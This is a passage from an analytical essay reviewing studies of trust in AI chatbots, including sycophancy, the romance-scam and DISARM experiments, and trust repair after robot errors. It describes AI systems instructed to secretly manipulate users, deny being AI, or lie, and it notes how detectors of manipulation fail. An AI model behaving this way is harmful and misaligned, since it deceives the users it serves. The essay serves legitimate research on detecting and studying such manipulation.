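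There is evidence that sycophancy can backfire when it is too obvious. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) cites experiments in which agreement combined with a very friendly manner reduced trust, because people found it inauthentic or manipulative. Cheng and colleagues' results from imagined disputes fit this pattern. The sycophantic response had a clear advantage in moral trust when its style was machine-like, but their estimates imply that a warm, chatty style removed almost all of that advantage.

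People can also recognise that a chatbot is validating them and like it anyway. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, let 500 people talk about a personal problem with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they wanted to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than those who picked another chatbot to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. In a separate three-week study by the same team, participants' ratings of how much each chatbot validated or challenged them matched how it was designed to behave. But they may not have known whether a chatbot that validated them would have validated almost anything they said.

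### Is sycophancy a gap in intent?

On one view, sycophancy is a clear case of a gap between stated and actual intent. A developer offers an assistant as a source of helpful and honest advice but trains it partly on users' ratings, and users rate agreement highly. If actual intent means what training brings about, then the system's actual intent includes winning approval, which conflicts with honesty whenever the truth is unwelcome. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) take this position in *Unknown Unknowns*. They count a pattern of covert influence as a "hidden intention" whether somebody planted it or it emerged from training, and one of their ten categories covers flattery and mirroring users' beliefs. Cheng and colleagues add that developers have little incentive to remove sycophancy because it encourages people to come back.

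The opposing view is that sycophancy is a defect that can appear without anyone intending it, just as nobody intended the medical assistant trained on forum posts to give bad advice. OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o after it became extremely sycophantic, as a company would withdraw a faulty product. Flattery is also visible to users, unlike a secret list of sponsored titles. And some users want encouragement, so a chatbot that encourages them is doing what they came for.

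The lack of a planner, the strongest point on the second side, affects blame more than whether there is a gap. If someone asks whether she was wrong to exclude a friend, expecting an honest opinion, and the model just takes her side, there is a real difference between what the developer offered and what training produced. That gap becomes a hidden aim when the developer knows about the tendency, keeps it because it brings users back, and does not tell them. In the experiments, the gap was also deliberate, because the researchers had instructed the model to take the participant's side.

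None of these experiments shows what happens to trust when users find out. Cheng and colleagues told participants at the end that they had programmed the chatbot to agree or disagree, but report no measure of trust after that. They expect that people might turn away from a sycophantic system once they recognize the sycophancy, as they would from a friend whose praise proved insincere. Ibrahim and colleagues leave for future work the question of whether openness about a chatbot's style would change people's preferences. The barking dog study comes closest to such a test, but Poonsiriwong and colleagues mixed flattery with four other tactics and did not measure trust in the chatbot before and after the warnings.

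Researchers could easily run the missing experiment by repeating the live conversations, telling half of the participants about the instruction, and then giving everyone the trust questionnaire. The result is hard to predict. Moral trust could fall sharply when participants learn that the chatbot's sympathy was automatic. But if they have come to believe that they were in the right, they might conclude that the chatbot's verdict was correct regardless of its instructions.

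### Recognition after being told

People sometimes have enough evidence to recognise a deception but do not use it until someone tells them what to look for. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied "romance-baiting", in which criminals build an emotional relationship by text message before pushing the victim into a fake investment. They asked volunteers to chat with two new acquaintances on WhatsApp for a week. The 22 who completed the study believed both partners were people, but one was an AI agent instructed to deny being an AI. Both partners followed a plan adapted from real scammers' playbooks, and on the last day each tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless app.

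Participants trusted the AI partner more than the human one, and 46% did what the AI asked, compared with 18% for the human. A few became suspicious during the week. One asked whether the partner was using AI to write his replies and believed him when he said he was typing between work projects. After the researchers revealed that one of the two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants identified it, compared with about 11 expected from guessing.

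Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, meaning that participants reinterpreted oddities they had earlier explained away. Hindsight bias can make people feel that they knew all along, but it cannot by itself explain how they identified the right partner, so they must have had real evidence. Bayes' rule offers a simpler explanation for why they had not acted on it. Suppose the oddities in one partner's messages were ten times as likely to come from a machine as from a person. Someone who knows that one of her two partners is a machine starts from even odds and ends up 91% sure, which matches the success rate in the study. Someone who has been assured that both are human, and gives this partner a 1% chance of being a machine, ends up only 9% sure.

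The study is more about whether people can identify a machine than whether they notice its aims. The human partners also followed a scammer's script, so participants could pick out the machine without recognizing the scam. Gressel and colleagues used a small sample, drawn mostly from a university community, and did not measure trust again after the reveal. Still, the same calculation applies to a hidden aim. It may also explain why definitions of manipulative tactics did not lead people to flag more of the Paris chatbot's messages, since learning what flattery looks like gives a user little reason to think that this chatbot is using it against her.

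Language models also have difficulty detecting hidden aims. Srivastav and colleagues generated answers with and without hidden intentions and asked other language models to tell them apart. When GPT-4.1 was told which kind of manipulation to look for, it missed 12% of the manipulative answers and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean ones. Without that hint, it missed 20% and wrongly flagged 19%. The reasoning model o3 missed 52% without the hint. This was an easy test, since the manipulation was overt and contained in a single answer.

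The problem is much worse when manipulation is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers are manipulative and GPT-4.1 checks all 10,000 without a hint. At the error rates above, it would catch 80 of the manipulative answers and raise 1,881 false alarms, so only about 4% of its warnings would be correct. A user who received such warnings would soon have good reason to ignore them.

An auditor with access to many conversations can detect a hidden aim more easily than a user or a detector that checks one answer at a time. In the bookshop, each customer saw one conversation and chose one book, and 78% of those who talked to the persuading chatbot reported no bias. An auditor could have seen from the sales records that 61% of that chatbot's customers chose a sponsored book, though only a fifth of the books were sponsored.

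## Mistake or deliberate choice: which costs more trust and which can be repaired

Sales records can show that the bookshop's chatbot sends too many customers to sponsored novels, but not why. A database fault may have pushed those titles to the top of every search, or somebody may have told the model to promote them. Customers got the same recommendations either way, but a fault counts against the system's ability, while an instruction counts against the shop's benevolence and integrity.

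The cause matters because it changes what a customer should expect next time. Mistakes tend to happen on hard tasks, and the shop has good reason to fix them. Steering happens where the customer's interests conflict with someone else's, even on easy tasks, and the shop profits from it until customers find out. After a deception, the customer also has less reason to believe the shop's explanation, having just learned that its statements can be false.

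### Apologies and denials between people

In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) showed 200 students a filmed job interview in which a recruiter confronted an accountant with a rumour from her last job that she had understated a client's capital gains on a tax return. Half of the students heard that she had not known the tax rules, and the other half heard that she had done it on purpose. The accountant then either apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied the story and blamed office politics.

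The accusation did more damage when it alleged deliberate falsification than when it alleged ignorance. In a pilot study, 71 other students rated the accountant immediately before and after the accusation. Their willingness to hire her fell by 2.8 points on a seven-point scale when she was accused of falsification, and by 2.0 points when she was accused of ignorance.

Which reply worked better also depended on the accusation. In a second experiment, after the interview, 444 students read an official ruling that declared the accountant guilty or innocent. The table gives average ratings of her integrity on a scale from 1 to 7. The "no ruling" columns come from the first experiment and the "guilty" columns from the second.

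| Accusation | Apology, no ruling | Denial, no ruling | Apology, then guilty | Denial, then guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know the rules | 5.3 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| Falsified the return | 2.7 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 2.7 |

Kim and colleagues explain the pattern by how people interpret a single act. A skilled accountant can have a bad day, so one error is weak evidence about her skill. But people assume that an honest accountant would never falsify a return, so one falsified return is strong evidence of dishonesty (in the probability model above, it has a high likelihood ratio). An accountant who apologises for an error therefore admits little and promises to do better. If she apologises for fraud, she confirms that she acted dishonestly, and her later honesty does little to offset this because dishonest people also behave honestly much of the time.

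The "guilty" columns show the risk of denial. An accountant who made an error out of ignorance but falsely denied it got the same integrity rating as one who had committed fraud, because the denial was itself a deception. After fraud, a false denial hardly affected the integrity rating, which was already very low, but willingness to hire her was 2.8, compared with 4.1 if she apologised.

Advice on crisis communication generally favours apology for companies too. However, in *Denial Outperforms Apology*, Fuoli and colleagues found that denial worked better for a company accused of deliberately abusing trust. In *Silence Speaks Volumes*, Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007) tested silence in two laboratory experiments with participants from two countries. Silence was a poor response to accusations of either dishonesty or incompetence, because it doesn't answer a suspicion of dishonesty and gives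 no sign that an incompetent person will do better. None of these responses helps a shop whose instruction has leaked, because it can no longer credibly deny the instruction and an apology confirms the intent.

### What a lie adds to the harm

Kim's participants judged a stranger's conduct toward somebody else, but in *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) had 262 students play a game for money against an untrustworthy partner. They varied whether the partner lied first. In each of seven rounds, the participant could keep $6 or pass it to the partner, which tripled it to $18. The partner then decided how much to return. The researchers had scripted the partner to return nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later one. Participants learned the partner's decision after every round, even when they had kept their money.

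Before each of the first two rounds, half of the participants received a note promising to return $12, a simple case of false stated intent. The other half received no note. Before round 3, the partner sent a promise to return $9 from then on, an apology, both or neither.

Among participants who got neither, those who had been lied to and those who had not were about equally unwilling to pass in round 3. As the partner kept returning $9, those who had not been lied to began to pass again, and by round 6 they were 36 percentage points more likely to pass than those who had. Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust never fully recovers from deception. "Never" is an extrapolation from four good rounds, and their estimate of the long-run gap, 37 points, has a standard error of 17. Still, the gap had grown in every round up to that point.

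The promise raised the chance of passing in round 3 by 58 percentage points for people who had not been lied to, but by only about 7 points for people who had. The apology had no significant effect in either group, perhaps partly because it gave no explanation, offered no compensation and did not mention the lie.

The harm was not quite equal, however. The false notes worked at first, making people 35 points more likely to pass in round 2, so more of the deceived participants gave up real money. Some of the lasting damage may come from those losses. But a hidden aim also does harm this way outside the laboratory. Customers rely on the bookshop's chatbot because the shop promises impartial advice, and the sponsorship then takes advantage of that reliance.

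Stated trust and behaviour agreed closely in this game. Of the 262 participants, 238 never reported more trust in a round when they kept their money than in one when they passed it. With chatbots the two often diverge, and the game's payoffs suggest why. Keeping the money guarantees $6, so a player who expects to get back either $9 or nothing should pass it only if she thinks the chance of $9 is above two-thirds. Her partner has no skill that could make up for bad intentions, whereas a chatbot with a hidden aim may still know far more about books than the customer does, which gives the customer a reason to use it despite distrusting it.

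### Robots that err and robots that choose

Any comparison of mistakes with deliberate choices has to hold the harm constant, because even ordinary errors differ in how much they reduce trust. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, showed 364 people the output of an image classifier that raised at most one false alarm in 14 pictures. Trust depended on the classifier's accuracy, how serious the false alarm was and when it occurred.

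*Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot* (Rezaei Khavas, Perkins and colleagues, 2021) uses a game in which the team loses the same number of points whether the robot seems incompetent or selfish. A person and a robot on the same team search separately for hidden targets. A gold star earns the team 100 points, and a red circle loses it 100. A pink triangle also loses the team 100 points, but adds 100 to the robot's own score. In one version of the game, the robot sometimes picks up red circles, which looks like incompetence. In the other, it picks up pink triangles in the same rounds, which looks like selfishness. After each round, the player decides whether to add the robot's points to the team's total or discard them, before seeing what they are.

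*Evaluation of Performance-Trust vs Moral-Trust Violation in 3D Environment* (Trivedi, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette, 2022) describes an online game played by about 100 people. The full results, published in 2024, showed that a selfish robot lost more trust than an incompetent one that did the same damage. This supports the prediction that people respond to what a harm reveals about intent as well as to the harm itself. The result may also reflect betrayal aversion, but a simpler possibility is that players expected the clumsy robot to improve and the selfish one to stay selfish.

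Kox and colleagues object that experiments with selfish robots are unrealistic, since robots are not greedy and have no use for points. They expect robots to harm people mainly through trade-offs, for instance by putting a team's goal ahead of one member's safety. The objection is weaker for commercial chatbots, because the companies behind them do have self-interest. Still, it led Kox and colleagues to run a more careful experiment.

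The study's 44 participants, mostly Dutch students, played scouts on two missions in a virtual landscape. Each followed a partner that could detect explosives and gave spoken directions. For half of them the partner was a human soldier and for half a four-legged robot, though an experimenter in the next room controlled both. Partway through each mission, an explosion a few metres ahead startled the participants but did them no harm. On one mission the partner then explained that its sensor "was too weak to detect the explosive", and on the other that it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. Both explanations acknowledged that the partner had exposed the participant to danger.

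Participants rated the partner from 1 to 5 before the explosion, just after it, and again after the explanation:

| Ground of trust | Mission with the error explanation | Mission with the choice explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | 4.0 → 2.4 → 3.0 | 4.2 → 2.4 → 2.8 |
| Benevolence | 3.8 → 3.1 → 3.8 | 4.0 → 3.2 → 2.7 |
| Integrity | 3.9 → 3.0 → 3.8 | 4.1 → 3.1 → 3.2 |

Before hearing any explanation, participants treated the explosion mainly as a failure of ability, and their ratings of ability fell about twice as far as those of integrity and benevolence. The error explanation repaired all three ratings, although ability recovered only partly. The choice explanation repaired only ability, while integrity barely changed and benevolence fell by another half point. The pattern was the same for the soldier and the robot.

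The wording may explain part of the contrast. The partner who had missed the explosive said "I failed to advise you correctly", which is close to an apology, while the partner who had chosen the risk defended the decision. Oddly, admitting to a weak sensor raised ratings of ability. Some participants evidently blamed the equipment instead of the partner, even when the partner was a robot and the sensor was part of it. Bookshop customers might similarly blame a chatbot's database instead of the chatbot.

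Participants liked the partner less after the choice explanation, but they were not significantly less willing to take it on another mission. For the robot, average willingness was 2.5 after the choice explanation and 3.2 after the error explanation. A study of this size could easily fail to detect a real difference that large, so the result is poor evidence that reliance did not fall.

### Whether people judge machines by their intentions

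Other research suggests that people should have responded differently to the soldier and the robot. Kox and colleagues describe a study in which a runaway trolley will kill a group of people unless a human or robot diverts it to a track with fewer people on it. Participants blamed the human for diverting the trolley and the robot for *not* diverting it. Hidalgo and colleagues concluded from a series of similar experiments that people judge humans mainly by their intentions and machines mainly by the outcomes of their decisions. Kormylo's investment game fits this conclusion, since participants who read a warning about conflicting incentives turned away from the human adviser but not from the algorithm.

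If people do judge machines only by outcomes, a chatbot with a hidden aim should lose little trust as long as its users are happy with the results. The military simulation is weak evidence against this. Only 22 people met each kind of partner, and they rated the soldier only 2.7 out of 5 for human-likeness, compared with 2.2 for the robot. Kox and colleagues suspect that the two virtual characters were too similar to bring out a difference.

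The experiments also measured different judgments. Onlookers in the trolley study made a moral judgment, while Kox and colleagues asked the person in danger whether the partner would act in her best interest. Someone can think it pointless to blame a robot and still expect it to put speed before her safety next time. The second judgment matters more for trust as this field defines it, and the search game and the military simulation provide fairly consistent evidence that it depends on intent. Kormylo's result remains an exception, notable because the study measured reliance with real money.

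### Robots that lie

The partner in the simulation was open about its choice. In *I Don't Believe You*, Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019) studied a robot that promised not to use a special power against the participant in a competitive game, used it anyway and then tried to make amends. Following Kim's design, they varied both how the robot framed the violation and how it responded. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, summarise the result as showing that an apology can help if people attribute the failure to a lack of competence. The wider evidence on robots is mixed. Kox and colleagues report that some studies agree with Kim that denial works better after a violation of integrity and apology works better after one of ability, while another found the reverse.

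Rogers, Webber and Howard (2023), in *Lying About Lying*, tested a lie meant to help the user. Their driving simulation had 341 participants online and 20 in person (Nanowerk, 2023). Participants had to rush a friend to hospital, and a robot assistant falsely warned them of police ahead so that they would keep to the speed limit. After participants learned the truth, the robot gave one of several replies. Some admitted the deception, with or without a reason, and one was just "I'm sorry."

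No reply fully restored trust, but the bare apology, with no admission of lying, restored the most. Rogers attributes this to people's tendency to assume that false information from a robot is a malfunction, an assumption that a vague apology leaves in place. Bai and Chen found a similar result in an experiment described by Webb and colleagues. A robot departed from the route a person had given it and then offered one of several explanations. Blaming outside circumstances repaired the most trust, and admitting a failure of integrity repaired the least.

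These results give firms a reason to call a hidden aim a glitch. Kim's accountant example shows what they risk if someone later finds the instruction, because lying about a violation is another violation. Whether the lie is worth the risk to a firm depends on how likely it is to be caught, and users seldom discover hidden aims on their own.

People condemn some robot lies more than others. *Robots that lie* (Brewer Gillham, 2024) describes a study in which Andres Rosero and colleagues gave each of 498 people one of three stories. In one, a care robot tells a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her late husband will be home soon. In another, a shop robot complains of pain while moving furniture. In the third, a housekeeping robot secretly films a visitor. Participants approved of the lie to the patient more than the other deceptions, because it spared her distress. They disapproved of the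 secret filming the most, and most said nothing could justify it. About half said the same of the pretended pain.

Rosero and colleagues classify the lies by whether they concern the outside world, abilities the robot lacks, or abilities it hides. But the stories also differ in who benefits from the deception, and secretly filming someone invades her privacy even if nobody lies about it. So the ranking may show that people object to deception that benefits someone other than the person deceived, whatever it conceals. Of the three robots, the one that films most resembles a chatbot with a hidden aim. Participants often blamed its developers or owners, which suggests that in such cases people may lose trust in the company as well as the machine.

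### Explanations and self-correction

Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert tested whether apologies, denials, promises and explanations could repair trust in a robot that had violated it several times. Webb and colleagues report that none of the four fully repaired belief in the robot's integrity or brought trust back to its original level. They add that trust may not have had time to recover before the next violation.

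Webb's own experiment used a single violation and measured trust throughout. Its 38 participants fought fires in a computer game alongside a robot, and some fires took both of them to put out. Halfway through, the robot declined to come when called. It told half of the participants "I'm busy" and the others that it first had to help someone leave the building. In both groups it was available again after 30 seconds and cooperated for the rest of the game.

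Trust, on a scale from 1 to 10, fell immediately from about 8 to 4.3 without the explanation and to 4.7 with it. By the end of the game it had recovered to 6.2 without the explanation and to 7.9, almost its original level, with it. The explanation did little to reduce the initial fall but seemed to help people interpret the robot's later behaviour. Results were less encouraging on a longer questionnaire that participants filled in before and after the game. Average scores fell by 6.4 points without the explanation and by 5.8 with it. Only the first fall was statistically significant, but the two are almost the same size.

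The robot in the fire game and the partner in the military simulation both chose to put something else ahead of the participant. Explaining the choice seemed to help the robot but hurt the military partner. Most people would accept the robot's reason, that someone in a burning building needed help more urgently, and participants then saw it cooperate. The military partner had risked the participant's safety to save time. If the reasons made the difference, trust can still be repaired after a deliberate choice, but the person has to find the reason acceptable. A chatbot could probably defend withholding a dangerous recipe this way, but it would be harder to defend a recommendation by revealing that a publisher had paid for it.

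Research on language models has concentrated on mistakes. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, recruited 120 people to chat with Drew, a friendly chatbot that used GPT-4o for small talk. During a conversation about health, Drew made a false claim, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Participants later received a correction from Drew, a web page, or a second chatbot called Dr. Kerry. All three reduced belief in the claim about equally. But participants who received the correction from Drew rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.8 in each of the other groups, a medium-sized difference (Cohen's d of about 0.6).

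Sen and Lee found that self-correction was better for their chatbot, Drew, than correction by someone else. In their comments, some participants took the self-correction as a sign of honesty or described the original claim as a good-faith mistake. Sen and Lee also conclude that self-correction avoids damage to a chatbot's credibility, but their design cannot quite show this, because nobody talked to a version of Drew that made no mistakes, and participants rated its trustworthiness only at the end.

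That inference would be risky if the chatbot had a hidden aim. It could correct itself about spinach and still conceal that it is selling something. The corrections might even earn it a reputation for honesty that makes selling easier, much as a strategic system can gain credibility by occasionally admitting doubt.

### Applying the robot results to language models

People will probably also distinguish mistakes from choices when they use a language model. Participants in the military simulation revised their opinion of their partner's benevolence even though it gave only a few scripted messages through headphones. A chatbot that holds a conversation gives people much more to infer a motive from. Sen and Lee's participants discussed Drew's good faith without being asked about intentions.

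None of the experiments above compares a language model's mistake with a deliberate choice that does the same harm. The bookshop would be a suitable place for that comparison. Every customer could use the same persuading chatbot, and afterwards half would learn that a software fault had favoured certain titles, and half that publishers had paid for the promotion. Because the books and conversations would not differ between the groups, any difference in trust, or in willingness to use the chatbot for the next book, would come from the explanation.

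The robot results may not fully apply to chatbots because most of the robots did visible harm. Participants saw an explosion, a loss of points or a fire that they could not put out alone, and heard the explanation later. A customer who has been steered toward a decent novel sees nothing wrong until somebody tells her about the sponsorship. The closest evidence is the last step of the military simulation, where hearing about the choice lowered perceived benevolence but raised perceived ability. If chatbots follow the same pattern, exposing a hidden aim should reduce moral trust much more than trust in competence.

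Language models often make false statements that nobody intended, so users can easily mistake a biased answer for an ordinary error. The driving simulation suggests that many people will accept that explanation unless someone tells them otherwise. Asking the chatbot may not help. In the robot experiments, the researchers wrote the explanations and made sure they fitted the story, whereas a chatbot's account of its behaviour comes from the same model that gave the biased answer, under the same instructions. A shop that tells its chatbot to conceal sponsorship can also tell it to call a sponsored recommendation a mistake if a user discovers it.

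Good behaviour will probably repair trust more slowly, too. Schweitzer's participants saw every decision their partner made, including what would have happened in rounds when they risked no money. The bookshop's customer cannot see which novel the chatbot would have recommended without the sponsorship, so a run of pleasant suggestions does little to reassure her.

On the other hand, a company can change a chatbot overnight by deleting an instruction or replacing the model, whereas a dishonest accountant cannot change her character so quickly. Sen and Lee cite research in which users ended up trusting systems that demonstrated a real improvement more than they had at the start. Words alone did not have this effect after repeated violations. Sen and Lee discuss demonstrated improvement as a remedy for failures of competence, where users can see the improvement for themselves. Customers cannot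 see that a shop has deleted a secret instruction, so they would need an independent auditor to confirm it.

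## What happens to trust when a chatbot's hidden aim is exposed

The robot experiments suggest that exposing a hidden aim should damage trust in a chatbot's motives more than trust in its competence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of this so far with a language model. Some participants learned of the chatbot's aim during the conversation, and the rest only at the debriefing.

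### The DISARM experiment

The 488 participants were American users of Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They rated eight statements, such as "Overworking can lead to better outcomes", from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), and answered four questions about their trust in AI assistants in general. Each then picked a topic from a short list of those they had rated low or been unsure about, and sent a chatbot seven to ten messages asking for advice on it.

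The chatbot ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. It had instructions to steer the participant toward a harmful end tied to the topic and never to reveal that it had an agenda. In the researchers' example, the chatbot pushes somebody who asks about managing money toward high-risk decisions.

Of the 488 participants, 250 used an ordinary chat window. The other 238 also had DISARM, an interface that exposes manipulation. After the third reply, a notice warned them that the chatbot could be manipulative, and tags appeared under every reply that had used a manipulative tactic, including earlier ones. Clicking on a reply highlighted the relevant phrase and named both the tactic (such as flattery or an appeal to authority) and the hidden incentive it might serve. A summary styled like a nutrition label counted the tactics used so far.

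Everyone then rated the statement again, and after that rated the chatbot and its advice. The researchers told both groups only afterwards that the chatbot had deliberately used manipulative tactics, and what its aim was. They then repeated their questions about the advice and about AI assistants in general.

On average, participants without flags moved 15.3 points toward the chatbot's position and those with flags moved 3.3 points, a medium-sized difference (d = 0.50). Confidence in the new ratings rose by about 11 points in both groups.

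Smith and colleagues describe this as a 78% reduction in the chatbot's influence, but that percentage is less reliable than the 12-point difference behind it. They offered people topics they had first rated low, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people rate again, even if nothing has happened in between. If this tendency accounted for 3 points of the change in each group, the chatbot moved one group by about 12 points and the other by almost nothing.

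Four of the eight statements were about AI or companies, such as "AI can help with decision making", and 100 of the 238 participants with flags discussed one of these. Learning that a chatbot is manipulative is a direct reason to doubt such a statement, apart from any resistance to persuasion. However, the effect of the flags did not differ significantly between topics, so this probably explains only a small part of the effect.

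### What fell and what held up

The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. Cohen's d compares the two groups before the debriefing, and a dash means the researchers did not repeat the question afterwards.

| Rating | No flags | Flags | Cohen's d | No flags, after debriefing | Flags, after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot had good intentions | 5.02 | 3.51 | −0.84 | – | – |
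| Ethical | 4.59 | 2.81 | −0.85 | – | – |
| Sincere | 4.51 | 2.89 | −0.76 | – | – |
| Reliable | 4.78 | 3.23 | −0.78 | – | – |
| Capable | 5.09 | 4.09 | −0.52 | – | – |
| Advice was accurate | 4.91 | 3.76 | −0.68 | 3.93 | 3.15 |
| Advice was biased | 4.30 | 5.55 | 0.67 | 5.28 | 5.85 |
| Plan to act on some of the advice | 4.24 | 3.23 | −0.52 | 3.63 | 2.81 |

As the robot studies suggested, the flags reduced trust in the chatbot's ethics more than trust in its ability. Smith and colleagues did not test whether the two effects differ, but in groups this large a gap between 0.85 and 0.52 is unlikely to be chance. The word "reliable" is a partial exception. Ullman and Malle, whose questionnaire supplied the four adjectives, count it as capacity trust, yet its ratings fell as far as those for sincerity. People may have read it as asking whether they could count on the chatbot, which they could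 not do if it was working for someone else, even if it was skilled.

Participants' plans to follow the advice also fell less than their trust in the chatbot's intentions. This fits the bookshop calculation for a chatbot that steers only some choices, since this chatbot did not have to use a tactic in every reply. The question was also easy to agree to because it was only about acting on "at least some" of the advice, and it measured intention rather than actual reliance.

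In one respect, trust fell surprisingly little. Participants who saw flags naming the chatbot's hidden incentives for most of the conversation still rated its good intentions at 3.5 out of 7, near the middle of the scale. The cautious wording may be responsible, since the notice said only that the chatbot *could* be manipulative.

The group without flags discovered the chatbot's hidden aim at the debriefing. Because the same people answered questions before and after it, their answers are the cleanest measure of the effect of discovery. Their rating of the advice's accuracy fell by 0.98 points (about 0.6 standard deviations of the original answers), and their plan to act on it fell by 0.61 points (about 0.3 standard deviations). As before, willingness to follow the advice fell less than opinion of it. Smith and colleagues did not ask again about good intentions or ethics, so the experiment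 has no before-and-after figure for trust in the chatbot itself.

Late discovery also reduced willingness to act on the chatbot's advice less than early discovery did. Participants without flags were more willing after the debriefing (3.63) than participants with flags had been before it (3.23). Those without flags had learned a general fact about the chatbot, whereas those with flags had seen particular sentences critiqued as they read them. Participants without flags had also spent a whole conversation accepting the chatbot's arguments, and somebody who now believes that overwork pays off will find the advice sound whatever the motive behind it.

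People may need a rebuttal of a chatbot's arguments as well as the truth about its aim. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) gave participants both in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards argued for a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about, and raised belief in it by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers then revealed that the model had misled people, and a second conversation corrected each false claim. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. Because participants received the revelation and the corrections together, we can't tell how much the revelation alone would have reduced belief.

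### Few users challenge the motive

Smith and colleagues also classified all 1,927 messages from participants who had the flags. About 40% offered no resistance, 28% disputed the content, for instance by asking for evidence or explaining why the suggestion did not suit the participant's life, and 24% tried to change how the chatbot was answering, often by demanding something more specific. Only 4.6% challenged the chatbot's motives, including one message that asked outright whether it was trying to manipulate the participant.

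That share includes messages from before the warning, but even if every challenge came after the third reply, challenges would make up only about 7% of the later messages. Participants' ratings show that they did care about the motive. The interface had already told them the chatbot's aim, so asking about it could add little. Participants also had to send seven messages, so they could not respond to the warning by closing the window, as many people would outside a laboratory.

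Participants who offered no resistance moved further toward the chatbot's position (a correlation of 0.28). Challenging its motives was not reliably linked to which way beliefs moved. These results do not show that arguing back protects people, because those who were already harder to persuade may have argued more.

### The flags came from the chatbot's own plan

In DISARM, the chatbot had to record before writing each reply which manipulation tactic it would use, if any, and which incentive the tactic would serve. The interface displayed this record and did not detect manipulation itself. Smith and colleagues call this an oracle design, and they chose it to test the effect of disclosure separately from the accuracy of a detector.

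The researchers had tried to build a detector. Two of them labelled 100 replies by hand, and a language model labelled the same replies from the text alone. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was between 0.35 and 0.49 for the two researchers, but only between 0.01 and 0.11 for the language model and the researchers, barely better than chance.

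The 12-point protection therefore applies when someone can read the chatbot's plans and is willing to show them to users. A shop with a secret sponsorship deal can read the plans but has a strong incentive not to publish them, and a browser extension designed to warn the shop's customers would have access only to the chatbot's text.

The weak agreement between the humans also suggests that participants may have lowered their trust because of the labels themselves. If careful readers often disagree about whether a reply is manipulative, some flagged phrases must have looked innocent. In interviews before the experiment, none of 12 people rejected a tag outright, which could mean that the tags were convincing or that people accept any warning. Putting false flags on an honest chatbot would settle the question. If trust fell just as far, the interface would be creating suspicion instead of improving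 trust calibration.

### The experiment behind it

Smith and colleagues took their chatbot, statements and several questions from *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026). Earlier work, including *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), had shown that chatbots with hidden objectives could move people toward harmful financial and emotional choices. Shen and colleagues studied everyday requests for advice, on subjects such as loneliness, investing or whether to trust companies with personal data.

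The 1,035 participants, from the United States and Britain, each talked to one of six versions of GPT-4o. Two versions secretly pursued a harmful aim, such as making the user dependent on the chatbot. Two others secretly pursued a benevolent aim, such as encouraging healthy ways of coping. The last two had no hidden aim and presented balanced pros and cons. In each pair, only one version drew on a profile of the participant's personality and values.

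A harmful aim roughly doubled the odds that a participant moved toward the harmful belief. Across all six versions, beliefs changed by 15.7 points on average. This figure is not directly comparable to the 15.3 points in the DISARM experiment, because Shen and colleagues counted movement in either direction. A person who moved 15 points away from the chatbot's position added to their average but would have lowered the DISARM figure.

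Their main finding was that almost none of the scores from four existing methods for spotting manipulation or judging persuasion had any relation to how much the conversations changed people's beliefs. The one exception, a rating of overall persuasiveness, correlated with the change at only 0.14. Language models that read the conversation and predicted the person's new rating did better, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46. A warning system that looks for manipulative wording would therefore interrupt many conversations that persuade nobody and miss some that change people's beliefs.

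After the conversation, participants rated how well-intentioned the chatbot seemed, and only later learned its aim. The researchers then asked only whether the aim was morally wrong. If they had asked about trust again, they could have compared people who discovered a secret plan to harm them with people who discovered a secret plan to help them. A similar fall in trust in both groups would suggest that people object to the concealment itself.

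### Spillover to other AI systems

Someone who discovers one chatbot's hidden aim may also come to distrust the rest. Smith and colleagues asked their four questions about AI assistants in general at the start of the study and again after the debriefing:

| AI assistants in general (1–7) | No flags | Flags |
|---|---|---|
| Give useful, competent advice | 5.26 → 5.04 | 5.22 → 4.84 |
| Have users' best interests in mind | 4.60 → 4.54 | 4.61 → 4.18 |
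| Are honest about what they are trying to do | 5.03 → 4.52 | 4.83 → 4.26 |
| I would act on their advice without checking | 3.29 → 2.99 | 3.47 → 3.07 |

Seven of the eight averages fell significantly. The exception was the belief that assistants have users' best interests in mind, which hardly changed among participants without flags. The declines were modest compared with the damage to trust in the chatbot itself, and the largest were in honesty, which the debriefing had called into question.

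Smith and colleagues conclude that exposure to a manipulative chatbot eroded trust in AI whether or not people saw the flags, but the data cannot support this because every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot and was told about it at the end. The fall in trust could have come from the conversation, the debriefing, or answering the same questions twice in a study that was evidently about manipulation. Including an honest chatbot for comparison would help separate these explanations, as would asking the questions again just before the debriefing.

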